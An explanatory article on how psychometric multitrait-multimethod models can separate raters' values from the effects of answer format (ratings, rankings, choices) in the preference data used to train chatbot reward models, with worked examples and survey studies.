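# Separating raters' values from the format they answer in when learning preferences

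## What a rater's answer contains

Companies that build chatbots train them partly on human judgments, usually through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People called raters judge texts that a model has written, and a second model, called a reward model, learns to predict their judgments. Developers then train the chatbot to write texts that the reward model scores highly. A rater can give each text a score (a rating), put several texts in order (a ranking) or pick the better of two (a choice). The same person can seem to want different things depending on which of these formats the developers use.

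Psychologists had the same problem with questionnaires and personality ratings long before chatbots existed. In psychometrics, the branch of psychology that deals with measurement, they have developed study designs and statistical models to separate what a person values from the effects of the answer format and from chance. These tools also apply to AI feedback, but developers seldom use them.

Ana, a hypothetical rater, is judging two chatbot answers to a question about whether to repair a ten-year-old washing machine. Output A is long and covers spare parts, energy use and warranties. Output B is three sentences long and offers the rule of thumb that a machine should be replaced if the repair costs more than half the price of a new one. Ana first sees the outputs one at a time and scores them for helpfulness from 1 to 7. She gives A a 6 because it is thorough, and B a 5 because it is right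 but thin. An hour later she sees them side by side and has to say which is better. She picks B because, next to it, most of A looks like padding.

By her ratings A is better, and by her choice B is. Ana need not have been careless either time.

A milder conflict arises when a rater gives two outputs the same score and then prefers one of them. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had annotators score two outputs on a five-point scale and then say which was better and by how much, with no option for a tie. Among pairs with equal helpfulness scores, 45.5% still showed an overall preference for one output. Some of that is probably chance, since three people with no real preference will all pick the same side a quarter of the time if forced to choose. The team also kept only the three most similar answers out of as many as five, which makes chance agreement more likely.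 But a five-point scale is coarse, so two outputs can both deserve a 3 without being equally good.

### How answers become a reward model

A reward model is usually a language model with a small extra layer that turns a prompt $x$ and an output $y$ into a number, $r(x,y)$. Training adjusts the model to reduce a loss, which measures how badly its numbers fit the raters' answers.

With ratings the loss is simple. If a rater gave the output a score $s$, the loss is the squared error

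$$(r(x,y) - s)^2$$

and for Ana's ratings it falls to zero when the model gives A a 6 and B a 5. Where several raters score the same output differently, the number with the smallest total loss is the mean of their scores. This is ordinary regression.

A choice supplies no score to aim at, so developers borrow a statistical model from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the method, derives the loss in a few steps. Suppose every output $i$ has a hidden strength $p_i > 0$, and the chance that a judge prefers $i$ to $j$ is

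$$P(i > j) = \frac{p_i}{p_i + p_j}.$$

Writing each strength as $p_i = e^{r_i}$ lets the score $r_i$ take any value, positive or negative, and turns the formula into

$$P(i > j) = \sigma(r_i - r_j), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Only the gap between the two scores enters. A gap of 0 means a 50% chance of preferring $i$, a gap of 1 means 73%, and a gap of 3 means 95%. Training looks for the scores that make the observed choices most probable, which is the same as minimising

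$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$$

over all pairs, where $y_c$ is the chosen output and $y_r$ the rejected one. If the model scores A one point above B and Ana chose B, the loss is 1.31. Once training has turned the gap round, so that B leads by a point, it drops to 0.31.

Ana's two answers conflict. Squared error is smallest when the model scores A one point above B, while the Bradley–Terry loss keeps falling as B's score rises above A's. A model that outputs one number per text cannot fit both answers, and neither formula indicates which answer is closer to what she values.

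Most developers avoid the conflict by using one format. According to Lambert, common practice is to train on comparisons and keep any ratings as metadata. Even when raters say how strongly they prefer an output, developers often record only which output was chosen and which was rejected. Neither format clearly gives better models, so the case for this practice does not rest on model quality. Wang and colleagues trained regression models on ratings and Bradley–Terry models on comparisons, using the same prompts and outputs. They tested the models on RewardBench, a collection of output pairs in which one is known to be better. The best regression model scored 93.0, and the best Bradley–Terry model trained from scratch scored 92.7.

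### What each kind of training leaves open

Adding 10 to every score in a Bradley–Terry model leaves every predicted choice the same, because the model uses only the difference between scores. The scores therefore have no zero point. Raters normally compare outputs to the same prompt, so a developer could add a different constant for each prompt without changing the fit. A high score means that an output beats its rivals, which may all be bad. Lambert similarly notes that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternative. Annotators in the HelpSteer2 project could answer that neither output was valid, but Wang and colleagues left those answers out of the training data. A Bradley–Terry loss has no term for them. RewardBench would not reveal that the scores fail to measure absolute quality, since it only tests which of two outputs gets the higher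 score.

The model's scale also measures how consistently raters choose, which developers easily mistake for how much they care. If 95% of raters prefer B to A, the fitted gap is $\log 19$, or about 2.9, whether those raters care a great deal or barely at all. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) write in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment* that it is unclear why a model first developed for matching players in games should turn comparisons of texts into reward values, particularly when raters compare only a few of the texts with one another.

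Ratings convey absolute quality better than comparisons do. A rater can give both outputs a 2, and the reward model will learn that both are poor. But the same score can mean different things from different raters. Suppose a second rater, Ben, agrees with Ana about every output but considers 4 a good mark, so he gives a 4 and a 3 where she gives a 6 and a 5. If Ana scores the outputs about washing machines and Ben scores the ones about tax returns, a regression model will learn that the chatbot is two points better on washing machines.

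*Constrained Dual Scaling for Detecting Response Styles in Categorical Data* describes rating as two steps, in which a respondent first forms an opinion and then maps it onto the scale. Distortion at the second step can stretch or squeeze the distances between opinions but keeps them in order. It can therefore explain why Ana might score two outputs 5 and then prefer B, since two different opinions can get the same number. But it cannot explain why she would score one output 6 and the other 5, then choose the one she scored 5. That reversal must be due either to chance or to the side-by-side screen changing her opinion.

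### Trait, method and random error

Psychometricians have a vocabulary for these parts. The trait is the quantity a measurement is meant to capture, such as how helpful Ana finds a text or how much she values blunt advice. The method is the way of measuring it, which in AI feedback is usually the format, though it can also be the particular rater or the occasion. Random error is whatever varies unpredictably from one answer to the next, as when Ana misreads a line or hesitates between 5 and 6. In the simplest version,

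answer = trait + method effect + random error.

Method variance is the systematic variation in answers that comes from the method rather than the trait. If researchers ask Ana the same thing twenty times and average her answers, the random error shrinks, but the method effect remains because it recurs every time. A measure can therefore be highly reliable and still be wrong. Reliability is the share of variance that is not random error, so a habit that Ana repeats consistently counts towards it.

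Podsakoff, Podsakoff and colleagues (2024), in *Common Method Bias*, averaged seven meta-analytic studies that had divided the variance in published measures among trait, method and random error. The trait accounted for 41% of the variance, the method for 24% and random error for 33%. These figures fall slightly short of 100% because one study reported medians. The method's share ranged from 18% in two of the studies to 32% in another. The measures came from fields such as marketing, education and organisational psychology, so the averages give reason to expect method variance in chatbot ratings, but they don't estimate how much there is. According to the same review, method variance can raise the correlation between two traits, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how strongly the methods themselves correlate.

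Response styles are the most familiar source of method variance in ratings. A response style is a person's habit in using a scale, whatever the content. One such style is acquiescence, the habit of agreeing. An acquiescent rater who is asked how helpful an output is, and then how honest it is, will score it high on both. *Assessing Emotional Intelligence Abilities, Acquiescent and Extreme Responding in Situational Judgment Tests* explains that acquiescence raises the correlations among all the items in a test, so unrelated qualities begin to look related. Another style is extreme responding, a preference for the ends of the scale, and some people have the opposite habit of staying near the middle. *Using a Mixed IRT Model to Assess the Scale Usage* cites earlier studies in which 25–30% of respondents favoured the extremes and 32–52% tended to agree. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*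 describes response styles as stable over time and consistent across traits. Researchers would expect a value to be stable too, so stability alone does not distinguish a response style from a value.

Non-differentiation, or straightlining, means giving the same or nearly the same answer to a series of questions. If a rater gives every output a 5, the ratings don't show which output is better. But the pattern alone does not prove that the rater was careless. *Straightlining prevalence across domains of social media use* warns that similar answers can be valid, and five decent outputs may each deserve a 5.

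A forced choice blocks some of this because raters can't agree with both options or score them equally. But it has its own method effects, which may include an effect of the order of the options. Wang and colleagues' annotators preferred the second output in 41.6% of tasks and the first in 36.5%. Stronger models may have written more of the second outputs, or the text annotators read last may have impressed them more. The helpfulness ratings favored the second output by about as much, which fits either explanation.

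### Campbell and Fiske's matrix

One number cannot determine three unknowns, so nobody can split Ana's 6 into its parts from the score alone. In *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, Campbell and Fiske (1959) described the data that would make the split possible. They treated every test as a trait-method unit, which combines particular content with a particular procedure, and argued that researchers need at least two traits and at least two methods. With only one method, a high correlation between two traits could mean that the traits are alike or that the method pushed both scores the same way. Researchers who measure only one trait can see whether two methods agree but have nothing to compare the agreement with.

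Suppose researchers want to know how much each of 300 raters values a warm tone and cited sources in chatbot outputs. They measure both in two formats. In the rating format, a rater's score for warmth is the average mark they give to warm outputs, and their score for sources is the average mark they give to outputs with sources. In the choice format, each score is the share of pairs in which the rater picks the warmer output, or the one with sources, over a plain version. Each rater therefore has four scores. The table uses invented numbers to show how these scores might correlate across raters.

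| | Warmth, rated | Sources, rated | Warmth, chosen | Sources, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warmth, rated | (.85) | | | |
| Sources, rated | .50 | (.82) | | |
| Warmth, chosen | .42 | .12 | (.75) | |
| Sources, chosen | .10 | .45 | .15 | (.78) |

The figures in brackets form the reliability diagonal, which shows how well each measure agrees with a repeat of itself. The validity diagonal, .42 and .45, shows the correlations between measures of the same trait in different formats. Different traits measured in the same format correlate at .50 for ratings and .15 for choices. The remaining cells, .12 and .10, are the correlations between different traits measured in different formats.

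Campbell and Fiske set four criteria for such a table.

1. The values on the validity diagonal should be clearly above zero and large enough to take seriously. This rules out two formats that have nothing in common. Here .42 and .45 pass.
2. Each validity value should exceed the correlations in its row and column between different traits in different formats. Otherwise the formats may agree only because some people score high on everything, however researchers ask. Both values are far above .12 and .10.
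3. Each validity value should also exceed the correlations between different traits in the same format. This rules out measures in which the format counts for more than the trait. The choices pass, since .42 and .45 are above .15. The ratings fail, since a rater's mark for warm outputs predicts their mark for sourced outputs (.50) better than it predicts their own choices about warmth (.42).
4. The traits should relate to one another in the same pattern whatever the format. This guards against mistaking a by-product of one format for a real connection between values. Two traits yield only one correlation per format, so a proper check needs three or more.

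The first criterion concerns convergent validity, the agreement of different methods about the same trait, and the other three concern discriminant validity, the separation of different traits. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) adds a corollary to the fourth, that correlations between traits should have a similar average size in each format. Here they differ, at .50 among ratings and .15 among choices. This suggests that something in the rating format raises the correlation between the two scores, most likely that some raters are more generous than others. Campbell and Fiske estimated method variance from the same kind of difference, comparing the correlation of two traits within a method with their correlation across methods. For ratings, these correlations are .50 and about .11.

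Real matrices can look much worse. In data on schoolchildren from 1934, which Campbell and Fiske reanalysed, classmates' ratings of courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive correlated between .63 and .78 with one another, but only between .10 and .16 with a word-association test of the same trait. The classmates were apparently rating their general impression of each child. Some of the best results Campbell and Fiske could find came from a study of 124 trainee clinical psychologists, who rated themselves and the teammates they had lived with for six days. Even there, self-rated assertiveness correlated .48 with teammates' ratings of talkativeness and only .46 with their ratings of assertiveness, which breaks the second criterion. Campbell and Fiske concluded that method variance usually exceeded trait variance. In the later averages of Podsakoff and colleagues, trait variance is well above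 method variance, but those averages come from statistical models fitted to many matrices, not from reading raw correlations by eye.

Random error makes raw correlations misleadingly low, especially for unreliable measures. The classical correction divides a correlation by the square root of the product of the two measures' reliabilities. It raises the .42 for warmth to about .53 and the .50 between the two ratings to about .60, so the ratings still fail the third criterion. Marsh and colleagues list this mixing of error with true variance among the weaknesses of the 1959 guidelines, along with the lack of a formal significance test. Psychometricians have since developed factor models to deal with both.

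For a validity diagonal to be good evidence, the methods must also be really different. Campbell and Fiske place reliability and validity on a continuum, from agreement between methods that are as similar as possible (reliability) to agreement between methods that are as different as possible (validity). In HelpSteer2-Preference, the difference between two outputs' helpfulness scores correlated .90 with the preference between them. The correlation is weaker evidence of validity than its size suggests, because the annotators scored both outputs and then compared them within the same task. Someone who has just given one output a 4 and the other a 2 is unlikely to prefer the lower-scored one.

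Campbell and Fiske accepted that statistics can't determine what should count as method, and made the distinction between trait and method depend on the test builder's purpose. Ana's generosity with marks is method to be removed if a developer wants to know which outputs are good, but it is the trait being measured if the developer wants to know how easily users are satisfied.

They also expected many matrices to show no convergence at all, and gave researchers three possibilities to check. In Ana's case, the first is that neither format captures how helpful she finds an output. The second is that only one does. The rating may be the better guide, because she took A on its own terms, or the choice may be, because only the comparison made her notice the padding. The third is that helpfulness is not a single thing for her, and that she works out a preference while answering, so two screens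 produce two preferences. Better measurement can recover what she values if one format is faulty. But if she constructs the preference as she answers, there may be nothing behind the two answers to recover, and the developer has to decide whether the rating or the comparison matters more.

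## Statistical models that split value from format

The invented table on warmth and sources suggests that generous marking raises the correlation between the two ratings. But it doesn't show how much of a rater's warmth score comes from generosity, because every correlation in the table combines the effects of traits, formats and random error, which can cancel out.

Suppose the true correlation between valuing warmth and valuing sources is .40, and that each rating is 49% trait, 20% generosity and 31% random error. The traits contribute .49 × .40, or about .20, to the correlation between the two ratings. Generosity, which both ratings share in full, contributes another .20. The observed correlation is therefore about .40, the same as the true one, although about half the variance in the ratings has nothing to do with the traits. The classical correction for random error makes the estimate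 worse, because it divides by the reliability of .69 and gives .57. *Evaluating the quality of survey and administrative data with generalized multitrait-multimethod models* (2015) concludes that a model has to include both random error and method bias, since they distort later analyses in very different ways.

### One equation for nine scores

Psychometricians write each answer as a weighted sum. For trait $i$ in format $k$,

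$$Y_{ik} = \lambda_{T,ik}\,T_i + \lambda_{M,ik}\,M_k + E_{ik}$$

where $T_i$ is the trait, $M_k$ is a method factor for the person's way of responding to the format, and $E_{ik}$ is random error. The weights $\lambda$ are known as loadings. When every score and factor has a variance of 1, and trait, method and error don't correlate with one another, the squared loadings are shares of variance. In the example above, the trait loading is .70 and the method loading .45. Survey researchers often use a variant, the true-score model, which writes the equation in two steps to keep random error apart from the method effect.

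The method factor captures only differences between people, such as Ana marking more generously than Ben on every trait. If the rating format raised everyone's marks by one point, the averages would change but the correlations would not.

Suppose the 300 raters now judge outputs for three traits (warmth, cited sources and brevity) in three formats (rating, ranking and choice). In the ranking format, they rank outputs that have one of the traits among plain versions. If they ranked warm, sourced and brief outputs against one another instead, a higher place for one would mean a lower place for another, and researchers would need Thurstonian models, which are designed for comparisons. With the plain versions, each rater has nine separate scores, one for each trait in each format. These scores yield 9 variances and 36 covariances, or 45 numbers in all.

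Researchers analyse these numbers with confirmatory factor analysis. They specify which factors affect which scores, and a program searches for the loadings and correlations that best reproduce the 45 numbers. Under the equation, the covariance between two different scores is

$$\text{cov}(Y_{ik}, Y_{jl}) = \lambda_{T,ik}\lambda_{T,jl}\,\phi^T_{ij} + \lambda_{M,ik}\lambda_{M,jl}\,\phi^M_{kl}$$

where $\phi^T_{ij}$ is the correlation between traits $i$ and $j$, and $\phi^M_{kl}$ the correlation between the method factors of formats $k$ and $l$. Two scores for the same trait have $\phi^T = 1$, and two scores in the same format have $\phi^M = 1$.

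Psychometricians disagree about how to represent the method part of a score. The correlated-methods model (in full, correlated traits and correlated methods) has a method factor for every format. The correlated uniqueness model has no method factors and instead lets the errors of scores in the same format correlate. Eid's *A Multitrait-Multimethod Model with Minimal Assumptions* (2000) presents a third model with one fewer method factor than there are methods, hence the label CT-C(M−1). For three traits in three formats, the models have these unknowns:

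| | Correlated methods | Correlated uniqueness | CT-C(M−1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trait loadings | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Correlations between traits | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Method loadings | 9 | – | 6 |
| Correlations between method factors | 3 | – | 1 |
| Error variances | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Correlations between errors | – | 9 | – |
| Total unknowns | 33 | 30 | 28 |
| Left over from 45 | 12 | 15 | 17 |

All three models have fewer unknowns than there are numbers to fit. A unique solution requires this, but it is no guarantee of one.

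### Why a method factor for every format often fails

The correlated-methods model follows the equation most closely, but it often fails to give a proper solution. Marsh and Bailey, in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1991), fitted it to 255 matrices from surveys of American schoolboys and 180 simulated matrices. It gave a proper solution for 24% of the real matrices and 22% of the simulated ones. In the other cases, the estimation did not converge, or it produced poorly defined or impossible estimates such as negative variances. Small matrices with small samples did worst, and none of those from real data gave a proper solution. The correlated uniqueness model gave proper solutions for 99% of the real matrices and 96% of the simulated ones. The "methods" in the schoolboy data were four survey years, not answer formats, but success rates were similar for the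 simulated data.

One cause is that the model infers six factors from only nine scores. A simple case shows the difficulty. Set all the loadings to 1, so that the covariance of two scores becomes

$$\text{cov}(T_i, T_j) + \text{cov}(M_k, M_l).$$

Adding 0.1 to every variance and covariance among the traits, and subtracting 0.1 from every one among the method factors, leaves all 45 predicted numbers the same. Some raters score high on everything, and one cannot tell from the data whether they value everything or answer generously in every format. The model is not identified, meaning that more than one set of estimates fits equally well.

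Real loadings are never exactly equal, but if they are similar, the data give only weak evidence for one split over another, and a little sampling error can push an estimated variance below zero or a correlation above 1. Marsh and Bailey found that larger samples and larger matrices helped.

Some failures are harder to spot because no single estimate looks absurd. Marsh reported one in *Confirmatory Factor Analyses of Multitrait-Multimethod Data* (1989), which reanalysed marks from six teachers who had each scored the same 139 student essays on six qualities, including mechanics, organisation and style. The correlated-methods solution was technically improper, and the method factors had much larger loadings than the traits, as though the marks mostly reflected each teacher's habits. But when Marsh added a separate school measure of writing performance, it correlated between .56 and .68 with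 the method factors and only between .14 and .30 with the traits.

That makes no sense if the method factors represent marking habits, because the teachers had worked independently and didn't know the students. Much more plausibly, the method factors had absorbed the teachers' agreement that some essays were better than others. When Marsh prevented the method factors from correlating with one another, the school measure correlated between .71 and .89 with the traits. Marsh found a similar problem in a study of attitudes towards the church, where attendance at services correlated more strongly with every method factor than with any trait. If a developer subtracted method factors like these from ratings of chatbot outputs, this would remove much of the quality that the reward model is supposed to learn.

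Marsh tried several constraints that force the program to return legal values, but they mostly hid the problem without fixing it. For example, they set an error variance to almost zero, with a very large margin of uncertainty.

### Letting the errors correlate

Marsh's preferred alternative was the correlated uniqueness model, which goes back to the psychologist David Kenny. It reduces the equation to

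$$Y_{ik} = \lambda_{T,ik}\,T_i + E_{ik}$$

and lets $E_{ik}$ correlate with the errors of other scores in the same format. If a rater's marks for warmth and sources still go together after the model has accounted for the traits, the rating format is presumably responsible.

The correlated uniqueness model doesn't require each format to have a single effect. With three traits this makes no difference, because three error correlations per format fit the data no better than three method loadings. With six traits there are 15 error correlations per format, which can fit patterns that one factor cannot. For the teachers' marks, this model fitted better than the correlated-methods model, so a teacher was probably strict about some traits and lenient about others, rather than equally strict or lenient about all of them.

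The simplification has two drawbacks. First, the error term contains the method effect as well as random error, so the model can't estimate the method's share separately and can make answers look less reliable than they are. Eid compared the models on six questions about sunbathing, tanning and avoiding the sun, with usable answers from 515 people. Reliabilities ranged from .25 to .78 under correlated uniqueness and from .57 to .83 under CT-C(M−1).

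The second drawback matters more for AI feedback. The model assumes that method effects in different formats are unrelated, yet the same person answers in all of them. A rater who hurries through the ratings will probably hurry through the rankings too. Any such overlap ends up in the trait factors, because nothing else in the model links the formats.

### Choosing a reference format

Eid derives the model in four steps from the true score of classical test theory, which is the average answer a person would give in a format if random error cancelled out.

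1. Researchers pick one format as the reference, for instance choice. They define the trait as the true score in that format.
2. They predict each rater's true score in another format, say rating, from the true choice score for the same trait, using a straight line.
3. The part of the rating that the choices fail to predict is the method effect.
4. They assume that a rater's leftovers for warmth, sources and brevity are proportional to one another, so that one method factor describes them all.

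With $k$ as the reference and $l$ as any other format, this gives

$$Y_{ik} = T_{ik} + E_{ik}, \qquad Y_{il} = \mu_{il} + \lambda_{T,il}\,T_{ik} + \lambda_{M,il}\,M_l + E_{il}$$

where $\mu_{il}$ is a constant. The residual from a regression doesn't correlate with the predictor, so the separation of trait and method follows from the definitions and needs no further assumption. The model also blocks the trick of moving 0.1 from the method factors to the traits. The reference format has no method factor, so any change in the trait covariances would spoil the fit there.

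Eid splits the reliable variance of every format except the reference format into consistency, which is the share the reference format predicts, and method specificity, which is the rest. A developer could use these figures to find out how much of a stable rating habit carries over to choices.

The drawback is that the trait becomes whatever the reference format measures. If ratings are the reference, Ana's generosity is part of the trait. The method factor for choices then contains whatever her ratings don't predict, which could be a bias in her choices or something she values that her ratings didn't capture. If choices are the reference, her generosity counts as a method effect, and any peculiarity of choosing becomes part of the trait. Researchers learn how well one format predicts the other, but neither analysis recovers a neutral value behind both. That may be enough for a developer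 who has good reason to trust one of the formats.

Statistical fit is a poor substitute for such a reason. Eid applied the model to ratings of 80 managers by themselves, their supervisors and their subordinates. The model fitted best with self-ratings as the reference, with a chi-squared (lower is better) of 19.5 on 17 degrees of freedom, compared with 23.7 for supervisors' ratings and 24.7 for subordinates'. But none of the three fitted badly enough to reject at the usual 5% level. Eid recommends choosing the reference on theoretical grounds and, where theory gives no guidance, checking which one fits best in two random halves of the sample. Among the sun questions, the one about trying to get a tan fitted best in both halves. This check makes the choice less arbitrary, but a good fit means only that what is left over from the other formats follows a simple pattern, and a format could fit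 well while being a worse guide to what people value.

### Raters from a pool, formats from a list

Whether a reference is needed depends on the kind of method. Eid, Nussbeck and colleagues (2008), in *Structural equation modeling of multitrait-multimethod data*, noted that researchers had often chosen their model by how well it fitted the data, and proposed different models for different types of methods.

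*Testing for measurement invariance and latent mean differences across methods* describes interchangeable methods as random draws from a set of equivalent ones. If an annotation platform assigns raters at random, and the developer wants to know how good an output is, Ana and Ben are interchangeable methods for measuring that output. *Collapsing factors in multitrait-multimethod models* describes a suitable model, in which the raters' method factors have a mean of zero and don't correlate with one another or with the trait. The trait is then the average judgment of the whole pool. No rater has to be the reference, and adding raters tends to bring the estimate closer to that average.

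Structurally different methods give different views of the same thing. *Convergent and Discriminant Validities of SCBE-30 Questionnaire* treats mothers, fathers and teachers as structurally different methods because each has a particular perspective on a child and they share only some of their information. These raters are not interchangeable, since a child's mother, for example, can't be drawn at random from a pool of equivalent mothers.

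Answer formats, like mothers and teachers as raters, are not interchangeable. A rater who scores one output at a time sees different information from a rater who compares two. Ratings, rankings and choices are also not a random sample from a population of formats. Averaging over raters estimates the opinion of the pool, but averaging over formats gives a figure that depends on which formats the developer included. For example, an average over two kinds of rating and one kind of choice will lean towards whatever ratings measure. CT-C(M−1) therefore suits formats better than a model that treats them as random draws.

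Feedback data often contain both types, since several raters from a pool may each use several formats. Psychometricians have extended Eid's model to data that combine the two. Marsh had already noticed in 1989 that the six teachers were a sample from a much larger group, but knew of no way to account for this in the analysis.

### What the models cannot separate

A trait factor captures whatever the formats have in common, which may not be the trait researchers had in mind. Suppose Ana mistakes length for helpfulness. She will probably do so whether she is rating, ranking or choosing. All three models' estimates of how helpful she finds an output will then include her taste for length, and the close agreement between formats will look like evidence of validity. A fourth format wouldn't expose the mistake if she makes it there too. Developers need outside evidence, such as whether users solved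 their problem, much as Marsh needed a school measure to see what the teachers' method factors contained.

Having only two formats, a common situation in AI feedback, causes a different problem. With three traits, the correlated-methods model would have 22 unknowns and only 21 variances and covariances to fit. Simpler models run into trouble as well, as the invented table on warmth and sources shows. Averaging its similar cells leaves four figures:

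- .435 for the same trait in different formats
- .11 for different traits in different formats
- .50 for different traits, both rated
- .15 for different traits, both chosen

The following estimates assume that the two traits behave alike and that the method effects of ratings and choices are unrelated. Dividing .11 by .435 gives a correlation of about .25 between the traits. The .435 is the product of two trait loadings, one for ratings and one for choices, and the table doesn't determine either loading separately. If the loadings are equal, the trait accounts for 44% of the variance in both formats, while the method accounts for 39% in ratings and 4% in choices. But loadings of .565 for ratings and .77 for choices fit just as well. With those loadings, the trait accounts for 32% of the variance in ratings and 59% in choices, while the method accounts for 42% in ratings and practically none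 in choices.

Both solutions reproduce all four figures, but a developer could read the first as showing that ratings and choices capture the trait equally well, and the second as showing that choices capture it almost twice as well.

Eid's model assumes that the reference format has no method effect, so the solution depends on which format is the reference. Using choices gives the second solution. Using ratings means attributing the whole .50 correlation between the two ratings to the traits. Since the traits correlate at only .25, their variance would have to be about 2, which is impossible because the total variance of the scores is 1. The data therefore rule out ratings as the reference in this case. Eid proved that with two formats the model has a unique solution if there are at least three traits and they all correlate. With two traits and two formats, it needs further restrictions,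 such as equal loadings.

The equation also has only one method factor per format, but a format can affect some traits and not others. Seeing two outputs side by side may change how Ana judges length without affecting how she judges warmth. Schmitt and Stults, in *Methodology Review*, considered the additive factor model inadequate for such interactions between traits and methods, and suggested direct product models as a possible solution. In those models, the format multiplies the correlation between two traits. Suppose two pairs of traits correlate at .20 and .60 across formats. An additive method effect of .10 raises these correlations to .30 and .70 within one format. Multiplying by 1.25 instead gives .25 and .75, so the more closely related pair gains more. The relation between trait and method can also be curved, for instance if a format distorts strong opinions more than mild ones.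 *Examining Quadratic Relationships Between Traits and Methods in Two Multitrait-Multimethod Models* covers this case.

When researchers ignore an effect that is specific to one trait in one format, it usually ends up in the error term. This may have happened in the invented table, where trait and method together explain 48% of the variance in choices in the first solution and 59% in the second, although the choices had reliabilities of .75 and .78. Some of the remaining variance recurs when the same people answer again, so it can't be random. Researchers can detect such effects by measuring each trait several times in each format and giving every combination of trait and format its own method factor, but raters then have to answer many more questions.

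### Varying several sources of error at once

Two question formats can differ in the number of options, their order and the wording. A single method factor combines the effects of these differences, so even a correct estimate of the total doesn't show how much each one contributes. In *Estimating stochastic survey response errors using the multitrait-multierror model*, Cernat and Oberski separate the effects with an experiment that varies several features of a question at once and a model that has a factor for each feature.

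The experiment used six statements about immigration in a British household survey. Each came with an 11-point or a 2-point scale, with "agree" or "disagree" listed first, and with positive or negative wording. Varying the order of the options was meant to reveal acquiescence, and varying the wording was meant to reveal social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make a good impression. Combining the three features gives eight versions of each statement. Answering all eight would have been tedious, and people would have remembered their earlier answers, so each respondent answered two versions in random order, on average half an hour apart.

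The model extends the general equation:

$$y = \lambda_T T + \lambda_M M + \lambda_A A + \lambda_S S + E$$

where $M$ is the effect of the 11-point scale, $A$ acquiescence and $S$ social desirability. The experimental design fixes the loadings in advance at 1, 0 or −1, which leaves far fewer unknowns. The 2-point scale has a loading of 0 on $M$, so it acts as a reference, much as in Eid's model. Sharing out the versions has a cost in precision, however. Although 2,314 people took part, only about 70 had answered any given pair of the 48 combinations of statement and version.

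The 11-point scale had the largest of the three effects, with a variance of .87, compared with .42 for acquiescence and .30 for social desirability. The trait variances ranged from 4.1 to 9.4. Random error exceeded all three biases, and for some questions the reliability was close to .3. The 2-point questions came out more reliable than the 11-point ones, but the model may account for part of that advantage. For 2-point questions, it estimates the reliability of a hidden, continuous opinion behind the yes or no, so it leaves out the detail lost when people have only two options.

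The evidence for what the factors represent is weaker than the evidence for their sizes. Cernat and Oberski compared the acquiescence factor with a separate measure based on seven other agree–disagree questions and found no clear relation. The social desirability factor was not clearly related to an established social desirability scale either, though it was slightly higher in face-to-face interviews, as expected. So the experiment shows that people's answers vary with the order of the options and the wording, but the psychological explanation remains uncertain. Memory of the first version may also have influenced answers to the second.

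*Measurement error when surveying issue positions* (Backström, Cernat and colleagues, 2025) later used the approach in a two-wave study of Finnish voters. A developer could do the same with chatbot outputs by varying the length of the scale, the order of the outputs and the wording of the instructions, and showing each rater only a few of the combinations. But the design can detect only biases that change with something the researchers vary, so a respondent who hides hostility to immigrants in all eight versions will still appear to favour immigration.

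## Parents' values for children, rated or ranked

In the best-known comparison of ratings and rankings of values, each person answered only one version of the question, rather than two as in Cernat and Oberski's experiment. This limits what researchers can conclude from the comparison.

The comparison grew out of work by the sociologist Melvin Kohn, who from the late 1950s asked parents which qualities they most wanted in a child. Working-class parents tended to stress conformity, meaning obedience, good manners and cleanliness. Middle-class parents tended to stress self-direction, including responsibility, self-control and an interest in how and why things happen. Kohn treated the two as opposite ends of one dimension, but his evidence came from rankings, and it was unclear whether ratings would show the same opposition.

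The General Social Survey, a national survey of American adults, tested this in 1980 with a list of 13 qualities. A random two-thirds of respondents ranked the qualities by Kohn's method, picking the three most desirable and the best of those, then the three least important and the least important of all. The top quality scored 5, the next two 4, the seven unpicked qualities 3, the next two 2, and the bottom quality 1. The remaining third rated each quality separately on a five-point scale from "not at all important" to "extremely important". Half of the ranking forms referred to the child as "he" and half as "a child", but the wording made so little difference that the analysts pooled the two versions.

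Alwin and Krosnick compared the two formats in *The measurement of values in surveys* (1985). A working paper on the same experiment, *The Measurement of Values for Children*, gives detailed results for 973 parents, of whom 655 ranked the qualities and 318 rated them.

### The same order but a different structure

On average, the two groups put the qualities in nearly the same order of importance, with a Spearman correlation of .966 (1 would mean identical orders). Honesty came first in both formats, and acting as a boy or girl should came last. But the raters considered nearly everything important, giving even the last-place quality an average of about 3.7 out of 5.

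The correlations between qualities were very different in the rankings and the ratings. In the rankings, a single dimension ran from obedience, manners and cleanliness at one end to good sense, responsibility and curiosity at the other. The ratings required two factors, one for self-direction and one for conformity, which correlated at +.678. So parents who put more weight on self-direction put less on conformity in the rankings, but tended to value both in the ratings. Neither model fitted well, and the rankings model fitted much worse, with a fit index of .66 compared with .91 for the ratings model (1 is a perfect fit).

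The averages can agree closely despite this, because a parent who rates every quality generously raises all 13 averages equally and leaves their order unchanged. Rating generously does affect the correlations, however.

### Why ranks produce an opposition

Each ranker's 13 scores add up to 39, whatever the ranker thinks. Scores with this property are called ipsative. A parent who moves obedience up has to move something else down, and this has a precise consequence for the correlations. Since a constant doesn't vary, the covariance of any one score $X_i$ with the total must be zero:

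$$\text{var}(X_i) + \sum_{j \neq i} \text{cov}(X_i, X_j) = 0$$

The covariances of obedience with the other twelve qualities must therefore sum to minus the variance of obedience. If all $p$ qualities have the same variance, the average correlation between them is $-1/(p-1)$, which is −.08 for 13 qualities, −.25 for five and −1 for two.

A small correlation of −.08 becomes stronger when researchers combine several qualities into one score. If every parent filled in the ranking form at random, regardless of their values, a total for three conformity qualities would correlate at −.30 with a total for three self-direction qualities.

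Ordinary factor analysis doesn't work on such data, because the last score can always be predicted from the other twelve. The working paper used a modified factor model in which the loadings on each factor sum to zero and the errors correlate with one another. Some loadings must then be positive and others negative, so any dimension found in rankings will have qualities at both ends. But the format didn't require obedience and curiosity to be at opposite ends. Both could have been at one end, with, say, popularity with other children at the other. The opposition between obedience and curiosity in Kohn's dimension is therefore a real finding, although the format guaranteed that the dimension would have two ends.

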